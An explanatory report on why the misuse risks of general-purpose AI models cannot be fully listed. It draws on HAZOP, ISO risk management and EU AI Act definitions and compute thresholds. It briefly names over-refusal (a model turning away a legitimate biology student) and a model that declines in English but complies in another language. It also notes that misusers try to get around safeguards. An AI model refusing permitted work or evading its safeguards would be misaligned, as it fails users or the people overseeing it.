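# Why the misuse risks of general-purpose AI models are hard to identify in full

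## General-purpose models and the ordinary way of listing a product's hazards

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of data and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A single model can draft a contract, correct a computer program and explain a paper on virology. The same skills can also help someone break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Several developers also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

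A developer has to know what forms misuse could take before it can guard against them. Specialists call this step risk identification, and it comes before estimating how likely or severe a harm is. Engineers have done it for chemical plants and medical devices for decades, using methods that start from a statement of what the product should do. That statement is hard to write for general-purpose models, partly because of how developers build such models.

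### How developers make a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model learns from examples, unlike ordinary software, which follows instructions that programmers wrote. It is a neural network, made of many layers of small calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. A training algorithm adjusts these strengths, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake.

Developers first collect text, images and other data from across the internet and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. They then pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a language model has to fill in words missing from lines of text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody needs to label anything by hand. Researchers call this method self-supervision. According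 to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Nobody gives the network a list of skills to learn. To guess the missing words in millions of documents, it has to form some internal representation of what words mean and how they relate. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's breadth to that representation, which it can use on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Developers can forecast part of the outcome. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how Anthropic, the company he co-founded, tracks pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text, and notes that it can predict how strong a model will be after pre-training. But a forecast of general strength doesn't identify which particular skills the model will have.

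Developers then train the model further by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. According to Kaplan, the reinforcement learning stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Other people can also do some of this training later. Fine-tuning modifies a model that already works, and Wang and colleagues point out that the fine-tuner doesn't need to know how the original developer built it. The original developer may not know who will fine-tune the model or for what purpose.

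A model is only one part of a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish OpenAI's GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. A system may also include filters that block harmful requests, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through many steps. The distinction matters for misuse because the same model can be used in both a closely filtered chatbot and an agent that runs commands on a computer.

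Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time, so the group changes with every important release. Their risks are especially hard to list because there is little experience with them. An engineer assessing a new pump can look up what went wrong with earlier pumps, but a frontier developer may be assessing a skill that no earlier model had. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

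### The stages of risk management

ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is the usual reference for how an organisation should deal with risk. It gives guidance for organisations of any size or sector, and ISO does not offer it as a basis for certification. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ISO 31000 process into five stages.

1. Planning: the organisation decides what it is assessing, in what setting, and how much risk it will accept.
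2. Identification: it finds and describes the risks.
3. Analysis: it works out how likely each one is and how bad the consequences would be.
4. Evaluation: it compares the results with the limits it set during planning.
5. Mitigation: it reduces the risks that exceed those limits.

A mistake in identification carries through everything after it, since nobody analyses or reduces a risk that nobody has found.

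ISO also publishes a vocabulary for the process, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. It defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm". A risk source is broader and includes any element that, alone or in combination, could give rise to risk. An event is an occurrence, or a change in a particular set of circumstances. In a hospital, a powerful drug is a hazard. A confusing display on the machine that delivers it is a risk source, although the display injures nobody on its own. If a nurse misreads the display and enters ten times the right rate, that is an event, and the patient's overdose is its consequence.

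### A product with one purpose

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is one of the most systematic ways to find such events. Imperial Chemical Industries developed it in the 1970s, according to *Applying a semi-quantitative risk assessment on petroleum production unit*, and it became standard practice after an explosion at a British chemical plant killed 28 people. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British edition of an international guide, sets out the procedure and lists medical devices among its uses. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) replaced that edition and also relies on guide words.

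A small team, generally four to seven people, divides the product into parts and writes down the design intent of each, meaning the range of behaviour the designer wants from it. The team then combines each feature of the part with a fixed set of guide words. The seven basic ones are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Each combination suggests a possible deviation from the design intent. The team looks for the deviation's causes and consequences, and notes what protection already exists.

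A syringe pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein. In one example, a nurse sets it to give 40 millilitres of a painkiller at 5 millilitres an hour over eight hours, and an alarm should sound if the line blocks. This design intent has five parameters (flow, dose, timing, drug and alarm), and pairing each with seven guide words gives 35 combinations.

| Guide word | Flow | Dose | Timing | Drug | Alarm |
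|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing moves through the tube | Patient gets none of the drug | Infusion never starts | Syringe is empty | Line blocks and no alarm sounds |
| More | Faster than 5 ml an hour | Over 40 ml in total | Runs past eight hours | Solution too strong | Alarms so frequent that staff ignore them |
| Less | Slower than 5 ml an hour | Under 40 ml in total | Stops before eight hours | Solution too weak | Too quiet to hear |
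| As well as | Air enters with the fluid | Extra dose on top of the 40 ml | Second infusion runs at once | Another drug contaminates the syringe | False alarm masks a real one |
| Part of | Some fluid leaks on the way | Only the first portion arrives | One programmed step drops out | One ingredient of a mixture is missing | Light flashes without sound |
| Reverse | Blood runs back into the tube | Nothing credible | Steps run in the wrong order | Nothing credible | Sounds in normal running, silent in a fault |
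| Other than | Fluid enters tissue beside the vein | Pump applies another patient's dose | Runs at night instead of by day | Wrong drug | Message names the wrong fault |

Two cells produce nothing credible, but BSI expects some empty spaces in such a grid. A team could examine timing further by adding the guide words "early", "late", "before" and "after".

For the "no flow" cell, the team next looks for causes. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, a study of computer-controlled pumps, lists loss of power, failed components, kinked tubing and an empty drug supply. Any of these would leave the patient without treatment, which can be serious within minutes if the drug wears off quickly. The existing protection is an alarm, but somebody has to be near enough to hear it, because pumps do not routinely send messages to staff elsewhere. The team might therefore recommend remote alerts.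 For "more flow", it would find a different protection, the software limits on dose and rate that hospital pumps now routinely have.

Listing hazards this way does not make pumps safe. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, and 87 models went through safety recalls, according to *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*. BSI also acknowledges that a HAZOP can miss hazards that arise between parts because it examines them one at a time, that it depends heavily on the team's experience, and that no technique of this sort can guarantee finding every hazard. But the pump's makers have a finite grid, so they can tell when they have examined every cell, and a regulator can check their work or add a missing column.

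A product that uses AI can still have clear limits on its use. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* applies an extended HAZOP to a self-driving bus. The bus depends on AI, but it has one job, and its designers can define the conditions in which it should operate.

### Where the method stalls

If a team draws up the same grid for a general-purpose model, with "answer" as one of the columns, some cells describe real faults, such as "no answer", or "part of an answer" when a user needs the whole. But the guide words don't help identify misuse, because the model can be misused without deviating from its intended behavior. A model that correctly explains how a virus enters human cells is doing what a biology student wants, and it does the same for a person planning an attack, possibly in the same words. A general-purpose model can therefore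 contribute to harm with every parameter in range, contrary to the principle behind the method, given in a HAZOP of a hospital oxygen supply, that a system is safe while all its parameters stay within their designed ranges (*Dynamic risk assessment of hospital oxygen supply system by HAZOP*).

Developers could supply the missing design intent from the detailed specifications they already write for how their models should behave, such as "refuses to help with weapons." The guide words would then be useful again. "No refusal" is an obvious failure, "part of a refusal" might be a model that declines in English but complies in another language, and "more refusal" is a model that turns away the biology student. This exercise would be a good test of safeguards, but it would not produce the list of dangers, because the team must already know which requests the model should refuse.

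Another reply is to study the product instead of the model. A shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on a general-purpose model can say what the chatbot is for. Wang and colleagues favour a similar approach to regulation. They think it should target uses and impacts, because uses as different as hiring and children's stories share little except the model's technical properties. Studying the product works for finding faults in the shop's service, but it can miss misuse. People who misuse a model do not say beforehand how they will use it, and BSI warns that a HAZOP considers only what appears in the team's description of the design. A description of a customer-service chatbot would not include any virology knowledge the model contains.

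General-purpose models are hard to test for a related reason. A developer who builds a model for a single task, such as predicting who will repay a loan, can hold back some past cases and count how often the model gets them right. The task determines what to test and limits the inputs. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has no such target or limits, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning instead, and scores for those abilities are often only weakly related to performance in real work.

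In a literature review organised by the stages of risk management, Ziosi and colleagues looked at the wider set of identification methods. They did not test the methods on a model. They conclude that frontier AI can strain techniques that engineers developed for bounded and deterministic systems, such as HAZOP and failure mode and effects analysis. In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts break a product into components and work out how each could fail and what would follow. A pump's components, such as its motor and sensor, each have a known function. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be in a neural network, where training rather than a designer determined what each weight contributes.

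Taxonomies, organised catalogues of known risks, avoid that difficulty because they do not depend on a design. They reduce blind spots and give different teams a common language. However, Ziosi and colleagues repeat a caution from a 2023 paper by Koessler and Schuett that a taxonomy takes a long time to build and, without data behind it, can seem more complete than it is. Incident databases record real events, but many depend on voluntary reports, so they favour incidents that drew public attention over those that were most likely or most severe. They also contain nothing about kinds of incident that have not yet happened, which may matter most for a frontier model.

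The review treats some of these difficulties as failures of practice rather than limits of principle. Ziosi and colleagues class unknown risks and unprecedented events as challenges to established risk management, but they class the question of how to include foreseeable misuse in an assessment as a shortcoming of implementation. They observe that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. They also find that company safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and attend less to the tools and settings in which people use it. Part of the present gap may therefore be work that developers have not done. New methods might also narrow it. The review cites a 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and co-authors that examines aspects of an AI system in place of the parts of a machine, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and the actions open to it, and traces paths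 to harm from them. This would give a team categories to work through, although someone would still have to decide which capabilities to include.

### The argument for incompleteness

The case that nobody can identify all of a general-purpose model's misuse risks rests on five premises.

1. Nobody specifies the capabilities of a general-purpose model in advance, so developers have to discover them.
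2. Adaptation, such as further training, new tools or more computing time per answer, changes those capabilities after testing.
3. Harm depends on who uses the model, with which tools and in what setting, so the routes to misuse multiply.
4. Even when a team knows a route, it has trouble measuring how much the model helps someone along it.
5. A finite number of tests cannot show that a danger is absent.

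Hence nobody can know that a list of the model's risks is complete.

Read loosely, the conclusion that risks cannot be identified in full applies to every product. BSI acknowledges this limit for any hazard study, and under the ISO vocabulary the risk left after treatment can include risk that nobody identified. An argument specific to general-purpose models therefore cannot rest on the limits of testing alone, because finite tests cannot rule out every hazard in a pump either. But the pump's makers know from its design, without testing, that a syringe that holds 50 millilitres cannot deliver 60, whatever the software does. They also study the pump shortly before they freeze the design, and they know roughly who will use it and where. The premises about discovery, adaptation and multiplying routes matter because, if they hold, the developer of a general-purpose model has much less knowledge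 of this kind. If developers could set firm upper bounds on what a model can do, or keep it unchanged and limited to known users, the contrast with the pump would shrink.

The conclusion does not strictly depend on the premise about measurement. In ISO's terms, estimating the size of a risk belongs to analysis, a separate step from identification, and a team can list a route without knowing how much the model contributes to it. The premise matters for how useful the list is, because a long list of routes of unknown importance gives a developer little idea of where to put its safeguards.

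A critic could also accept the whole argument but deny that it matters much. A developer might start from a few outcomes it must prevent, such as an engineered epidemic, and work backwards through the routes that lead to them. Engineers do this with a fishbone diagram, which traces a known failure to its possible causes. The developer would then need to find the steps those routes share, and could leave many of the routes unlisted. Whether that is enough depends on how many routes avoid the shared steps and whether the developer started from the right outcomes.

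## How EU law defines general-purpose AI

The makers of the syringe pump could fill in their grid because they had first written down what the pump was for. EU product safety law similarly requires a manufacturer to state a product's intended use, and many of the manufacturer's duties follow from that use. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI across most of the economy, started with the same approach. Its drafters then had to write rules for models without a declared use, and they defined such models by their capabilities.

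### Laws built on a stated purpose

Two definitions in Article 3 of the Act belong to the older approach. Their current wording is given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. The "intended purpose" of an AI system is the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops the AI, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

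According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, the idea of an intended purpose comes from EU product safety law and is hard to apply to products such as ChatGPT that have no specific purpose. It works well for a syringe pump, whose purpose is to deliver a set dose to a hospital patient. Foreseeable misuse of the pump includes a tired nurse silencing an alarm or a visitor pressing a button. The manufacturer can list such behaviour because it knows who will be near the pump.

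Misuse of a language model is harder to identify because the law defines misuse as a departure from the intended purpose. If the purpose is to answer questions, answering an attacker's biology question is intended use. A provider can narrow the purpose by banning weapons work in its terms of use, which makes any such work misuse, but the provider still won't know how people will break the ban. Both definitions apply to AI systems, meaning working products. A model that nobody has yet built into a product therefore has no intended purpose in this sense, although its provider must tell companies that build on the model which tasks it is meant to perform, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

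The Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in April 2021. According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a history of AI definitions, the Commission organised the proposal around each system's intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants would count as high-risk and carry strict duties, while a spam filter would carry almost none. General-purpose AI had no obvious place in this scheme because, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, it has no specific purpose that could attach it to a risk category.

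In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which address providers who leave a system's purpose open. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including them. It can do this because the Act lists the high-risk uses, such as recruitment and border management, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways to misuse a model. A provider can also avoid the rule by excluding high-risk uses in its documents, even though this doesn't change what the system can do.

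### From intention to capability

The Council, which represents the governments of EU member states, agreed its version of the law in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It added the term "general purpose AI system" for a system that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating. The definition still depended on what the provider intended, but it allowed that intention to be broad.

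ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. That June, the European Parliament adopted its own text, which Gstrein and colleagues describe as the first draft to take full account of the new technology. Parliament borrowed the term "foundation model" from AI research and used it to mean a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It attached duties to the model itself because it wanted developers to look for risks early, whatever the final application.

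General-purpose AI became one of the most disputed subjects in the AI Act negotiations in autumn 2023, when France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments opposing Parliament's approach. The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The final Act drops "foundation model" and "generative AI" as legal categories and defines general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI systems separately.

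The Council's text depended on what a provider *intends*, and Parliament's on what developers *design* a model for. The Act as adopted instead covers any model that *displays* generality. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by having intended something narrower, but deciding whether a model qualifies now requires finding out what it can do.

### The definitions in the Act

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model has to meet three conditions:

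- it "displays significant generality";
- it is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks";
- other developers can build it into a variety of systems or applications.

The definition applies whether a company sells access to the model or gives it away as a download. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market are exempt. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data only as one case it includes, so a model trained in another way could qualify.

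The Act does not specify how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range. The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, give some guidance. Recital 98 suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network) and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

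The Act also leaves the term "AI model" undefined. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from laws, standards and academic papers and found 83 for AI systems and related terms but only 43 for models. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface. The distinction can matter in practice. Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues note that the data may have remained embedded in the model, where changes to the service would not remove it.

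Recital 97 similarly distinguishes models from systems. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT clearly qualifies, but a shop's customer-service chatbot might not if the shop has managed to restrict it to orders and returns. The chatbot's underlying model would still be general-purpose, and under recital 97 the rules for models continue to apply after a model is built into a system. This partly addresses the difficulty with studying only the product, since any knowledge of virology in the chatbot's model remains the model provider's concern.

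Providers of a smaller group of models have extra duties to assess and reduce risks, and two more definitions determine which models are in that group. One is "high-impact capabilities" (Article 3(64)), which are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the leading general-purpose models. The standard is relative, so the same model could meet it one year and fall short the next. It also covers only recorded capabilities, so it can't include a dangerous skill that nobody has noticed in the leading models.

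Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and people who use a model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The legislators plainly had deliberate misuse in mind, since Recital 110 mentions offensive cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the lowering of barriers to weapons development.

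In the definition of misuse, "reasonably foreseeable" describes human behaviour around a product with a stated purpose, but in the definition of systemic risk it describes the effects of a model that may have no such purpose. The model's provider then has to work from what it knows about the model's capabilities, which is a weaker starting point than a stated purpose if some capabilities are still undiscovered.

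Under Article 51, a model can be classified as posing systemic risk in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations by a computer). The second is by designation. The Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers seven criteria in Annex XIII, including the model's size, the kinds of data it handles, its autonomy and its access to tools. Another criterion is reach, which a model meets if it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

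A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it can't do this by arguing that safeguards have removed the danger. The Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, so it still classifies the model as one with systemic risk. This rule is sensible for misuse, because people who want to misuse a model will try to get around its safeguards.

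The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change the definitions of intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, general-purpose AI or systemic risk. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu also narrows the definition of "safety component" and adds definitions for two sizes of company.

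### Counting operations

Phrases like "significant generality" give companies little help in working out whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI apply to their models. To address this, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines in July 2025 that explain how it will enforce the law. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission considered it infeasible to list the capabilities a general-purpose model must have, because such models and their uses vary so much, so it chose an indicative test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language (including computer code and speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it found no other type of output that confers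 such a wide range of capabilities.

A model that passes the test is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and an unusually versatile model may qualify even if it fails. The Commission therefore uses the number of operations only as evidence of whether a model meets the Act's definition.

For many language models, a provider can estimate the number with a short formula:

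operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of a word. For each token, the network performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more. The Commission takes the formula from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and co-authors and applies it to several unnamed models.

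| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | Yes |

Model A has more than six times as many parameters as model C but falls below the compute threshold because its developer trained it on much less data. Under Recital 98's guideline of a billion parameters, model A would be more likely than model C to count as general-purpose. A developer could reach the much higher figure of 10²⁵ floating-point operations by training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

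Providers can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train, or 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. The chips averaged half their top speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so training took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. Since the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, the estimate for a model this close to the threshold could fall on either side of it.

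The European Commission chose 10²³ partly because of which models it looked at. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, it first proposed 10²² and raised the figure tenfold after a public consultation. The earlier figure took account of smaller models that universities and non-profit groups had trained for research, which the Commission decided were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

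### Who answers for a modified model

The guidelines also count computing operations to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. It does if the modification takes more than a third of the operations used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

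This threshold is high enough that someone modifying a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could use up to 3.3 × 10²⁴ more without becoming the provider of the modified model. That is 33 times the amount at which a new language model is presumed to be general-purpose. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects the number to grow.

The Commission acknowledges that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" from modifications this large, and argues that the duty to assess the risk should therefore pass to whoever made them. But the threshold is based on the assumption that a modification's effect grows with the computing power used to make it. The Commission offers no evidence that the effects of smaller modifications are foreseeable, and a modification that takes little computing power may matter a great deal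 for misuse if it removes safeguards or adds a dangerous skill.

In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission explains that all versions one provider develops from the same large pre-training run are legally one model, even if the provider sells them under new names. The Commission chose this rule for legal certainty, because it could not yet say where one model ends and another begins. As a result, a single legal "model" can have quite different capabilities from one year to the next. If the model has systemic risk, its provider must keep reassessing it throughout its life, so new versions can still be examined.

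### Hard cases

Several examples in the guidelines concern models that take a lot of compute to train but do only one thing. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, ten times the indicative figure. It meets the indicative test because it produces text, but it falls under the exception for narrow models. A weather model trained with the same amount of compute does not meet the test, because it generates neither language nor images from text, and its narrow range of tasks confirms that it is not general-purpose.

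The weather model is easier to classify than the transcription model, because the form of its output rules out most other tasks. The transcription model produces text, which is also the output of many other tasks. To be sure that it can't also summarise or translate, its provider would have to test it for abilities beyond the one it was built for. The exception for narrow models therefore depends on a claim about what a model cannot do, which is difficult to establish by testing.

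The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, which take actions on a computer as well as answering questions. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent is typically a system with a general-purpose model inside, so the rules for both apply. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic risk. This means assessing part of the surrounding software, but the tools may come from another company, and the model's provider may not know about all of them.

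The protein model ESM3 is the hardest case. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, trained it on 2.78 billion proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Biologists can use it to design new proteins, for instance for medicines. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce the risk that someone uses the model to develop a biological weapon. They conclude that the current rules do not require this.

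Parts of the Act support including ESM3. Its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, above the figure in recital 98, and the model can predict structures, generate sequences and annotate functions. Recital 110 refers to biological weapons, and Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of data to consider. The Commission could designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model even though its training took far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But only general-purpose models can be placed in that group, and it is doubtful that ESM3 qualifies. It doesn't generate human language, and the guidelines exclude models of "physical systems" that can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

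The compute figures further weaken the case for classing the smallest version of ESM3 as general-purpose AI. Anyone can download this version, and it worries Qureshi and colleagues most. They report that it took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but the ESM3 paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), gives that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* does the same. By the formula, one pass through the 771 billion tokens in the training data would take the small version roughly 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, so it would need more than fifteen passes to reach 10²³. It may therefore fail the test on compute as well as on language.

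Researchers also disagree about how dangerous ESM3 is. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier, but they describe these ratings as subjective and did not test them. They cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus data from the open version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

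The legal problem would remain even if ESM3 proved harmless, because a future biological model might not be. Qureshi and colleagues think the quickest solution is for the European Commission to read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3. The Commission could do this because the guidelines are not binding and allow exceptions. It also accepted in an earlier set of answers that a model could be general within a single type of data if that type is flexible enough. One drawback of a broad reading is that if several tasks within protein science make a model general-purpose, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and air quality might qualify too.

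They also suggest revising the guidelines, using export controls or biotechnology law, or amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. Amending the Act would be slow, but it would address the mismatch most directly. A model's generality makes its dangers hard to list in advance, but specialised models can also be dangerous, and their dangers may be easier to identify.

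### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Regulators like training compute because providers can estimate it before training begins, which they can't do with any measure of capability. According to Recital 112, developers have to reserve their computing resources in advance, so they know early whether they will cross a threshold. In the guidelines, the European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities but considers it the most suitable option for now.

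Training compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability as developers find better training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same performance. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year, 2.8 × 10²³ after two and 4.6 × 10²² after three. The last figure is below the indicative figure for a general-purpose model. The rate may not hold for three years, and progress on general benchmarks may not carry over equally to a particular skill such as designing a virus. But even at a threefold rate, the compute required would fall below 10²⁴ within three years.

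A fixed threshold can therefore miss models as capable as those it once caught, and it can also catch too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ operations in the following months. Many of them will presumably not be among the most advanced. The Commission can change the threshold, but the two problems require opposite changes. It would have to raise the threshold as developers spend more if it wants to cover only the leading models, and lower it as training becomes more efficient if it wants to catch every model with a given dangerous skill.

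The Act mostly favours the first aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. This is defensible if attackers can already use something better, since an older model would then add little to what they can do. It is much less convincing if the best models are available only through closely monitored services while anyone can download a somewhat weaker one. A model's ability to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure does not depend on how it ranks against other models. On a strict reading, a risk stops being "specific to" high-impact capabilities once ordinary models also pose it, even though more people can then exploit it.

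Developers can also transfer capability between models through distillation, in which they train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Under the guidelines, the provider counts the computation that generates those outputs, unless the resulting data is public, but doesn't count the training of the larger model. The smaller model can therefore gain abilities from a huge training run that isn't included in its compute total. This exclusion is practical, since a provider might not know how much compute went into another company's model, but it makes a low total less reassuring.

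In the December 2026 article on measuring capabilities, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

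Those models were at most ten times above a threshold that dates from 2023, and some may not have exceeded it, since Kaplan gave only an upper limit. Two models with similar compute totals could have very different abilities if one used newer methods. The overestimates also mean that outsiders can't reliably check a provider's compute, so regulators depend heavily on what the provider reports.

The threshold still works reasonably well as a trigger for closer examination, particularly for a model that does not exist yet, and the Commission can use designation to cover models that the threshold misses. But designation requires evidence about capabilities or impact, and somebody has to collect that evidence for models whose providers had no duty to look for systemic risks.

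### A category for uncertain effects

Some legal scholars object to the concept of systemic risk itself. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about general-purpose models into the law instead of resolving it, because systemic risk is a flexible but uncertain category. The definitions partly support this criticism. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training run is large enough. A provider can therefore apply all of these definitions without identifying any way in which its model might hurt someone.

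The category also triggers risk assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* contends that nobody can clearly predict the harms of foundation models, so conventional risk assessment can't account for them adequately and may give regulators false confidence. Koessler and Schuett raised the same concern about taxonomies. This is a good reason to distrust any assessment claimed to be exhaustive, but a weaker reason to avoid assessments altogether, because a regulator without one would know even less.

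Gstrein and colleagues call the criteria for systemic risk vague and complex, and the figure of 10²⁵ overly precise by contrast. They suspect that legislators at some point stopped working through the technical details and simply gave the authorities the means to investigate the largest models. But they also think flexibility may have been the deciding factor for legislators, and they regard the Act as a move from reacting to technology towards steering it. A closed list of dangerous capabilities would have been clearer in 2024, but legislators would have had to amend it whenever a model acquired a skill that was not listed.

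The case for flexibility is strongest when deciding who should investigate. A legislator can require the developers of the most advanced models to look for large-scale dangers without knowing what they will find, much as a city can require fire inspections without knowing which buildings have faulty wiring. As a result, companies have less legal certainty, and the Commission gains considerable discretion over them.

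The law's flexibility also helps only if the Commission uses it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a press report of an internal note, the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. If the threshold doesn't change and the criteria remain vague, providers will in practice be working with an ageing compute threshold, even though the law allows for a flexible category.

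## Capabilities that developers discover after training, with cyberattack skill as the test case

EU law classifies a model by its capabilities, so someone has to identify them. The first premise in the argument that misuse risks are hard to identify in full is that developers can discover these capabilities only after training, because nobody specifies them in advance. Cyberattack skill is a good test of this premise because researchers have measured it since 2023, success is fairly easy to check, and in 2026 it improved faster than the people measuring it expected.

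### Capability, propensity and affordance

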